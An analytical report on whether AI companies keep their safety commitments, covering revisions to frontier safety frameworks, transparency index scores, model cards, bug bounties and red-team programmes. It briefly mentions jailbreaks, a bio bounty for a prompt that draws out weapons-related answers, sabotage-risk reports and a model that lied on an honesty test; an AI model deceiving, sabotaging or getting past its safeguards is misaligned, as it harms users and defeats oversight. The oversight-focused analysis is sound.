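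The timing of one change suggests how strong that pressure could have become. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. It also dropped the requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic did publish a report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and the new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months.

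People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. Williams and Freund pointed out that the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional, although Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and didn't correct people who read it that way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled years of conversations in which Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on other companies. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Their complaint is fair because Anthropic put the pledge in its headline summary and the condition in a footnote, and it benefited from the reputation this earned it.

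The new policy is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those its framework relates to. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, but the commitment not to develop or deploy such models doesn't constrain anyone if a company can turn its thresholds into recommendations for other people.

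Version 3.0 is still a clear case of open revision. Anthropic announced it, explained it at length and called it a comprehensive rewrite.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced the new version and explained several changes, including a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's footnote because the public would at least find out when OpenAI used the clause.

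OpenAI was less open about another change. In 2023, it had promised to test not only its base models but also versions fine-tuned, or given extra training, for particular kinds of misuse. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The 2025 policy no longer generally required this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that OpenAI had left the change off its list of revisions. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, also records that OpenAI removed a provision that month without noting it in the changelog. On this evidence, OpenAI published the revised policy without disclosing this change, much as Anthropic did with its escape clause.

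Google DeepMind has both loosened and expanded its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2, published in February 2025, warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3, published that September, added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Google made both revisions openly, announcing them and publishing them as numbered versions. Within seven months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all revised their frameworks to include competitors' actions as a possible reason to do less.

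Meta's framework had no recorded update by December 2025. According to excerpts collected by METR, Meta still promised at that point that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the danger, "we will stop development". This looks firmer than the other three, but Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that was no more helpful to terrorists than a competitor's might not meet that definition, however dangerous both were, so the definition may have worked as a competitor clause all along.

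METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Both totals include Anthropic based on version 2.2 of its framework, so both are now out of date.

### Changing a policy without editing it

A company can also keep a policy's text unchanged but interpret it differently when a launch is at stake. Comparing versions of the policy can't detect this. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, collected three disputes of this kind.

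- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.
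- Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". Its updated Deep Think mode, also released in February 2026, scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.
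- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the rule didn't apply to a model made for coding.

The xAI case is the clearest because the rule set a specific number. A rule doesn't really bind a company that can add an exception a week after publishing it. The Google case is the least certain because the company may well have done the extra tests without publishing them. The Midas Project campaigns on these issues and is reporting its own findings, but its account includes the companies' replies, and none of the three companies denied the basic facts.

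OpenAI's case is a bigger problem for defenders of flexible policies. If OpenAI had meant something narrower than it wrote, it could have revised the text before launch, and outsiders could have debated the change. Instead, it waited until release to settle the meaning, so it got the benefit of a looser rule without having to announce one.

### Is revision just learning?

Defenders of these changes usually argue that companies wrote the early promises before anyone knew how to write them well, and that the field learns by revising them. Anthropic called its policy a "living document" from the start. Williams and Freund agree that frameworks have to evolve as the models do, and they credit Anthropic for being willing to change its policy.

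There is decent evidence that companies have tightened their safety rules as well as loosened them. During 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board, the power to approve external reviewers of its risk reports. It also began requiring itself to disclose every redaction. Some of the loosened rules seem to have been poor ones. For example, Anthropic no longer has to test on a schedule that made the tests worse.

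The timing of the changes is less reassuring. Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise and narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the two months before it first used ASL-3. It replaced the research threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Timing alone can't show whether Anthropic was revising its policy honestly or retreating from it, because a company learns what a rule requires by trying to follow it, and that happens just before the rule takes effect.

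The stated reasons for the changes are a better test. Anthropic justified the change on insiders by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to misuse one by tricking it past its safeguards. That argument might be wrong, but it's about whether the rule prevents harm. For the change to the pause pledge, the main argument was that competitors wouldn't pause too, not that the pledge was badly drafted.

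Anthropic said in its February 2026 announcement that it had recognised from the beginning that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It had hoped that by the time those requirements applied, the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient." By 2026, Anthropic had learned that governments hadn't coordinated as it had hoped and that the critics had been right about the incentives.

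Ambiguous thresholds are a more serious problem, and here the defence is partly right. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it stops all work, people will argue about where the threshold is. Karnofsky's point about pressure is a valid lesson for designing these policies. But Anthropic had already handled ambiguity another way in May 2025, when it couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution. The company chose not to extend that approach to levels where the safeguards would cost far more or might be impossible for one company to build alone.

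Williams and Freund mildly favour the rewrite, after a negative first reaction, because they think honesty about constraints is better than keeping a pledge the company wouldn't follow. That seems the better of the two options. A government that believed the old pledge would have been relying on a pause that probably wasn't coming. It also means the original pledge was worth less than it appeared, and readers should discount a similar pledge from another company until that company has given something up to keep it.

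### Companies with nothing to revise

As of December 2025, eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the kind of framework they promised. METR's index lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework about AI that runs on its devices.

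The number of companies with published safety policies has barely changed. METR (2025) had already counted the same twelve companies in March 2025, a month after the Seoul commitments' deadline, so no others published a policy over the next nine months. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in early 2026. Some of the twelve, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies in 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed.

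The lack of newcomers after the deadline fits the idea that attention matters, but it doesn't show decay, because the companies that didn't publish never had a framework to neglect. It is also weak evidence about the firms with the most advanced models, since all the leading American developers published frameworks.

### A policy that changed what a company did

The best evidence that a safety policy works is something the company did because of it, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons and switched them on in May 2025. It reported in February 2026 that it had been improving them since, and the July 2026 version of its policy requires it to keep protections at least that strong. Anthropic described the cost as reasonable, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule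 that threatened a launch. Most of this information comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, which they can't do with a promise to pause.

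## Are model cards and company disclosures kept up?

Disclosure is one of the easier safety practices to check for decline, because a company has to write a new model card for every major release but can leave its safety framework unchanged for a year. Several leading companies published less about their 2025 models than about earlier ones, especially about how they built them. But the drop was much smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and the evidence on the safety sections of model cards is mixed.

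### Three editions of one index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measurements of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT score what each company discloses about its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company earns one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; the model's abilities, risks and release; and how people use it.

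*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Taken at face value, transparency improved in 2024 and then lost most of that gain in 2025.

Much of the jump in 2024 came from a change in method. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies themselves. For the second, they asked companies to write their own reports, and fourteen did. These reports are public, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, but the companies wrote them because they were asked. According to Stanford CRFM (2024), the research centre behind the index, all eight companies that appeared in both editions improved.

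Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not included | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | not included | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | down by less than 10 | AI21 Labs |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | the researchers |
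| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | not included | 55 | 18 | −37 | the researchers |

### How much of the fall is decay?

About two-thirds of the drop in the average came from a change in which companies the index covered. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored about 22 on average, and five companies from 2024 left. The average for the nine companies that stayed fell from about 55 to 49, compared with a 17-point drop for the index as a whole.

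The trend also depends on the starting year. Six companies have been in all three editions, and their average score rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of that rise. They scored very low in 2023, when the researchers had only public documents to assess, and both later wrote their own reports. The average for the other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell from about 45 to 38.

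The indicators also changed in 2025. The first two editions used the same 100, but only 9 of those carried over unchanged. The researchers derived another 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and the other 55 were new, including ones on bug bounties and whistleblower protection.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index made several indicators stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. To get credit for a reproducible test, it had to publish the code and prompts. Other indicators became easier to meet. A company had to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and it could earn a point for saying that a supplier held the information.

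These changes were sensible because the old index awarded points for statements that contained almost no information. But a company could have lost points even if it disclosed exactly the same things in both years. AI Lab Watch faced the same trade-off when it rebuilt its scorecard.

A third problem is that some companies don't write their own reports. Fourteen did in 2024 and seven did in 2025, so the researchers compiled the other six reports for 2025 themselves. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Some of those six are probably more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something a company must have published anyway, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these and the rest averaged 3.5, a much narrower gap. A good part of the difference in overall scores therefore seems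 to come from whether the company wrote its own report.

Companies also raised their scores by responding to the drafts. They sent clarifications, corrections and new disclosures, and the final scores were almost ten points higher on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are all smaller than the average gain from this one exchange, so they are weak evidence that anything changed.

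Mistral's fall is the largest, but it's hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its flagship also changed from a model with public weights to a closed one, which is a business decision rather than neglect.

Meta's and OpenAI's scores are better evidence of a real decline. Both companies wrote their own reports in both years, so a change in reporting method can't explain their lower scores. Meta and IBM scored within four points of each other in 2024, but a year later they were 64 points apart on the same new indicators. Stricter indicators could explain part of Meta's drop, but they evidently didn't lower every company's score.

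IBM is an unusual comparison, however. It estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably has fewer secrets to protect than the companies with the most advanced models. It also sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what went into a model. IBM copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout, so some of its 95 points reflect care in filling in the form.

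The cleanest test would be to compare the nine companies on only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on these, but they gave examples rather than totals. The test is feasible because the Foundation Model Transparency Index's scores for each indicator are public, but it would be crude. Each company could earn only nine points, so one lost disclosure would lower its score by 11 percentage points, and nine indicators are too few to stand in for a hundred.

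The drop in participation may be the clearest sign of decay in the exercise. Half of the companies that wrote reports in 2024 did not do so in 2025, and no new companies replaced them, which left seven. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to take part, down from 74%. Some of the change has innocent explanations. The researchers contacted more companies the second time, at least one of the 2024 group (Aleph Alpha) had changed its business, and Anthropic worked with the researchers extensively without writing a report. But writing the reports takes staff time every year, and one company that declined said its team was too busy.

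### Information that companies stopped giving

Individual answers are more convincing than averages, because nobody has to trust a scoring system to see that a fact has gone missing. Wan and colleagues collected several cases in which a company had disclosed something in the 2024 edition and did not disclose it, or disclosed less of it, in 2025:

| Company | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
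| AI21 Labs | Figures for training compute, energy use and carbon emissions | None of the three |
| AI21 Labs | Trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | No figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power | No supplier named |
| Amazon | Would tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | Does not disclose its protocol for new versions |
| Meta | Trained on 16,000 chips of a named type | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
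| Meta | Categories of harmful behaviour the model should avoid | No similar list for Llama 4 |

AI21 Labs is the most striking case because it is otherwise one of the most open companies, with the third-highest score in 2025. For its earlier model, it reported 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes. For the next one, it gave none of these figures, though it clearly could have calculated them again, and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes.

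None of these lapses is a broken promise on its own, because the 2023 White House commitments didn't require companies to publish their electricity use or name their suppliers. Several of the lapses also have little to do with safety.

In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it enforced its rules on misuse. Human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for violations, and the company warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, OpenAI's flagship in their 2025 edition, and quoted a line about the model refusing to generate certain images. OpenAI may well enforce its rules as strictly as before, but outsiders have less information in the newer card to check whether it does.

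Some companies openly withhold information as a matter of policy. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30, sometimes with detailed reasons. For example, Google argued that exact training compute figures could help competitors and bad actors work out how it builds its models. Open refusals like these can leave the public knowing less than before, though they aren't the same as letting disclosures lapse.

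Companies still disclose little about training compute. In the 2025 edition, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for their final training run, and the companies thought to use the most were also the most secretive about it. In September 2026, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) replied that companies already track their computing power and should have to publish it.

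Disclosure has improved in at least one safety area, the protection of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies in the White House study scored zero on it, but a year later eight of the thirteen companies in the index disclosed some of their measures. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attributed part of the gain to companies disclosing new information for the index. Companies sometimes publish more when asked a specific question every year, which makes the fall in participation more worrying.

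### Old and new models on the same criteria

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the same 24 indicators to old and new models, so changes in the index's criteria did not affect the comparison. The indicators came from the 2025 index and all concerned pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The researchers scored the documents for 41 models or groups of models and compared each release with the one before it in ten model families.

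Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Overall, later releases lost 38 disclosures and gained 28. DeepSeek declined most steadily. Its first three models scored 6 points out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and then 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6, then recovered to 8. Mistral improved from 1 to 3.

This is fairly weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The net loss was ten points over 24 comparisons, or less than half a point per release. One four-point drop came from comparing Microsoft's Phi 4 with a small multimodal version, which isn't a straightforward successor.

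Two features of the method also favour the older models. Islam and Zaman scored the documents as they stood in 2026, so companies had had more time to add material about their older models. They also credited a new model with an old description only if the company had explicitly stated that it still applied, so a developer that changed nothing and didn't repeat the description would have lost points. Islam and Zaman say that a loss doesn't prove that a company withdrew a document or changed a practice.

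A tracker that publishes only total scores can miss lost disclosures, because a total can stay the same or rise even when a developer stops disclosing something. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from one of the most open model families, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three disclosures and lost three others, including the amount of compute used in the final training run. Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 2, but Meta no longer disclosed the breakdown of languages in its training data.

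The study covers only models with public weights, so it leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic and includes Google only through its smaller Gemma models. It also excludes safety testing. It can show whether companies keep up their technical documentation in general, which is some guide to their habits, but a company could easily keep up its documentation and neglect its safety testing, or the reverse.

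### Late and missing model cards

Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google was keeping its public commitments to release such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, but no technical report, although it had written long ones for earlier Llama models.

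A model card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model and outside researchers are deciding what to test. But someone who visits the website a year later will find the card and count the promise as kept, even if the card was late. To catch late cards, a researcher has to record when each model was released and when its card first appeared.

One indicator in the 2025 index comes close to measuring whether companies publish risk test results on time. To earn the point, a company must test its model's risks before release and publish the results alongside the model. Only four of the thirteen companies earned it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve, though, published tests of what their models could do.

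Six of the thirteen companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such results with significant releases. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point, and Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Those three didn't necessarily break their promise, because the indicator is worded differently. But the scores suggest that Google's delay was not an isolated lapse in the industry.

It is much less clear whether companies have become better or worse at publishing model cards on time. The researchers merged their older risk indicators for 2025, so the figure of four has no exact counterpart in 2024. They also assessed only one flagship per company, chosen as of May 2025. A company could write a thorough card for its flagship and a thin one, or none, for the cheaper models that many people use. The index is also now well over a year out of date, and the industry releases new models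 every few months. One late card in 2025 isn't enough to tell whether Google's later cards were also late.

Dates matter just as much for pages that a company is supposed to keep updating, such as OpenAI's safety evaluations hub, which shows test results for its models. Readers can judge whether such a page is kept up by checking whether it includes the newest models and how soon after release they were added.

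### Are the cards getting thinner?

OpenAI, at least, seems to have described its models' limitations and uses more clearly over time while disclosing less about how it built them. Islam and Zaman cite a 2024 study by Xu and Mustafaraj that found this pattern in the documentation of successive GPT models.

The 2025 index fits that pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on safeguards built into the model, but none on training compute or the properties of their training data. OpenAI also earned none on basic facts about its model, such as its size. Wan and colleagues concluded that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model itself.

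For anyone mainly interested in safety, this is better than the reverse, because outsiders can learn more about a model's danger from a careful test of whether it helps people make weapons than from the number of chips that trained it. But none of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a good result reflects ability or memorisation.

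The safety sections also have gaps. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well those safeguards worked. Only IBM released a risk test that outsiders could fully reproduce. Five companies, not including Google or Meta, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

Meta's scores don't fit the explanation that companies are protecting trade secrets but still reporting on safety. Between 2024 and 2025, its score fell most, by 13 points, in the part of the index that covers abilities, risks, safeguards and release. In 2025, it earned one of the five points on risks and none of the five on safeguards.

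## Do reporting channels and red-team programmes keep working?

AI companies were still adding reporting channels and red-team programmes in 2025 and 2026, but there is very little public evidence about whether the older ones still work. These are the hardest safety mechanisms to judge from outside. Anyone can check whether a company has published a model card for a new model, but flaw reports and the replies to them are usually private, so a company can stop answering reports without changing its website. Red-teamers also often sign agreements not to discuss their work.

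### Following one report

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that works on several companies' chatbots. The researcher has to submit a report. Each company then has to acknowledge the report, triage it (work out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is), fix the flaw and tell the researcher what happened.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products and found none at 36% of them. Among companies that build their own models, the figure was 8%. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and talked to people who find such flaws. Many of these people had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting systems. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, accepted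 anonymous reports.

A company may not want reports of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks came up 11 times in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, and only three companies accepted them as eligible. Fear of legal action may deter other researchers from reporting, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. When researchers don't report a jailbreak, the company has almost no sign that anything went wrong, because it sees only that few reports are arriving. The jailbreak may end up on social media instead.

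Among the policies that mention AI, 65% gave a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that don't. Some companies allowed themselves 90 days, and others promised only to reply as soon as possible. Without a deadline, the researcher can't tell whether a reply is late or isn't coming. An automatic message doesn't help much because it only confirms that the form works.

To triage a jailbreak report, staff need to reproduce the jailbreak, which requires knowing which version of the model the researcher used, through which product, and sometimes in which country. According to Longpre and colleagues, most systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A report that lacks these details can sit in a queue for months even if nobody has decided to ignore it.

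Careful reports can stall too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs sent to the maintainers of open-source software. Each had been checked by a person and included instructions for reproducing the bug. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected two, and the other 14 had no definite verdict when the paper was written. Some of those may have needed more time. These maintainers also don't work for AI companies with large security budgets, so the result is better evidence of how often good reports stall than of how OpenAI or Google would treat them.

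A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by changing the code, but a jailbreak may need new training or a new filter, and a slightly different prompt may still work afterwards. Piao and colleagues quote Google's policy as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". A company can therefore close a report without having solved the problem, sometimes for good reasons. Companies also rarely pass reports on to competitors, so one chatbot may get a fix while others stay vulnerable, unless the researcher has reported the jailbreak to each company.

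If a company never tells researchers what it did about the flaws they reported, it may still fix those flaws, but the researchers have less reason to report others. The channel could then receive fewer good reports each year, and the company might take the decline as a sign that its models had become safer.

### What the scores measure

The available scores mostly measure documents. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of 34.4% for third-party reporting at the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues gave a different group of companies an average of 43% for monitoring their models after release, a new section of the Foundation Model Transparency Index with seven indicators:

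| Company | Indicators met, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 7 |
| Writer | 6 |
| AI21 Labs, OpenAI | 5 |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 4 |
| Google, Mistral | 3 |
| Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | 0 |

The two averages do not show an improvement. Only three of the seven indicators concern outsiders who find flaws: whether the company has a bug bounty that covers the model, a process for disclosing flaws, and a stated policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The others cover subjects such as incident reporting and coordination with governments.

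Anthropic ran a bounty programme but did not earn the point for it because it had not disclosed key terms, while OpenAI earned the point by describing its own programme in detail. Neither result depended on how quickly the company replied or whether it paid anyone.

The best evidence of change over time comes from archived policies. Piao and colleagues compared old and new versions and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. Most changes concerned which products and flaws were eligible. In 2024 alone, the researchers counted fifteen cases of a company covering AI vulnerabilities for the first time. Microsoft updated its policy most often, mainly to refine its rewards, so it was evidently maintaining the policy.

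The study is good evidence that many companies expanded their policies, but the way the researchers chose their sample makes it weak evidence that few abandoned them. They traced the history only of companies whose policies mentioned AI when the researchers collected them, so a company that launched an AI bounty in 2023 and deleted every mention of it in 2024 would not have been in the sample.

None of these studies timed AI companies' replies, so they provide no baseline for showing that replies have become slower or rarer.

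### OpenAI's programmes since 2023

OpenAI's programmes are easier to follow than most because the company has announced so many of them:

| Programme | Opened | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | April 2023 | 409 rewarded vulnerabilities by March 2026 |
| Red Teaming Network | 2023 | Closed to applicants since December 2023 |
| Red-teaming contest for two open-weight models | August 2025 | A single contest with a $500,000 prize pool |
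| Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Rewards of up to $7,500 |
| GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty | April 2026 | Application deadline passed in June 2026 |

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is the most doubtful case. OpenAI (2023) invited experts from many fields to help test its models. It stopped taking applications on 1 December 2023 and added a note that applications "may re-open for future rounds in the near future". In June 2026, two and a half years later, the note was still there and the application form was still closed.

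OpenAI's red-teaming network is closed to new members, but the experts it recruited in 2023 may still be at work. In December 2024, when OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, it listed the network as part of its existing testing. The closed application form doesn't show whether OpenAI stopped calling on these experts in 2025. Members may not feel free to say which model they last tested, because OpenAI warned applicants to the network that projects often come with non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely.

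There is better evidence that the security bounty works, because OpenAI has paid people. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded vulnerabilities since the launch, or about 12 a month. However, a running total can't show whether the pace has changed. OpenAI could have paid for 300 in the first year and very few since. Totals from two or three dates would be much more useful, and OpenAI could easily publish them.

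The newer programmes cover more kinds of flaw. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety Bug Bounty would accept reports of serious abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a jailbreak doesn't qualify if it only produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Either of two OpenAI teams may handle a report. That makes sense for flaws that involve both safety and security, but reports can easily get lost when teams share responsibility. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward, $7,500, is for severe problems that the finder can reproduce consistently.

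OpenAI designed two of the programmes for particular models. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a contest that covered gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only GPT-5.5, and only in one desktop product. It offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester who found a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions.

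Red-team contests for a single model end by design, so their closure isn't decay. But OpenAI promised the White House that it would include outside red-teamers for each major new model the promise covers, so it has to repeat the contest or use other outside testers each time. Researchers can check each release to see whether it did, as they do with model cards.

The record for other companies is patchier. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Anthropic may have narrowed its own bounties, judging by its transparency page. Overall, the visible trend is towards more bounties. The programme most likely to have declined is OpenAI's red-team network, although OpenAI has never said it closed the network.

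### Time to test

A red-team programme can also get weaker while it keeps running. If testers used to have two months with a model and now have a week, the company can still truthfully say that it red-teamed the model.

Cuts to testing time wouldn't show up in the main scoring studies. Neither Wang and colleagues' red-teaming indicators nor the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index cover how long testers had, so a company that cut testing time by 90% could keep the same score in both.

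To verify a report that a company has cut testing time, an outsider needs to know when the testers received something close to the final model. The release date is public, but the earlier date usually isn't, and testers under a non-disclosure agreement may not be able to reveal it. The claim then depends on what staff or testers say, much like the claims about OpenAI's compute pledge. Even with both dates, a shorter testing period wouldn't necessarily mean less testing, because a company that has automated its tests can do more in a week than it used to, though outside experts in biology probably can't.

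### Whistleblowing

Outsiders can at least send in a bug bounty report to check whether anyone still answers, but they can't check a whistleblowing channel this way because it is meant for employees and has to keep their reports confidential.

The whistleblowing indicator that Wan and colleagues used measures only whether a company discloses a policy on protecting whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute also asked companies about their protections in its survey and let its reviewers consider how the companies had behaved.

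Meta is the institute's clearest example of a gap between policy and practice. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. This is a serious problem even if Meta's hotline is well staffed, because employees deciding whether to report something will pay more attention to what happened to the last person who spoke out than to the wording of a policy.

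It isn't clear that Meta's channel has decayed, though. The institute didn't publish how many reports were received or what became of them, and that information would be hard for any outsider to get. A low number would also be ambiguous, since employees might have nothing to report or might be afraid to report it.

The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that neither company ever set one up. It told both to create and publicise a policy.

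### Response times in ordinary software

Researchers have much better data on ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, used 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. The initiative passes reports to software makers and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws that outsiders report in its Chrome browser, with a median of 50 days in 2020–2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

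So reporting channels don't necessarily slow down as they age. But the figures include only the flaws that somebody fixed, so a company could ignore more reports every year without changing its median. The Zero Day Initiative also sets a deadline and publishes the date of each report. The medians are all just below that deadline, so companies are probably working to it. A lone researcher who reports a jailbreak has much less leverage.

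Reports sent in bulk do far worse. *SoK* found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them, and that the problem is older than language models. Even a conscientious maintainer who receives hundreds of reports at once may never get through them.

### When a channel gets too many reports

Attention can break a reporting channel as well as sustain it. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool used in phones, cars, games consoles and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, started a bug bounty in 2019 that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the team had to read over 20 reports on average to find one, up from six or seven.

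Many of the bad reports were AI-generated descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg first asked people to say whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could come back with new accounts, and publicly shaming people helped only a little. Stenberg stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

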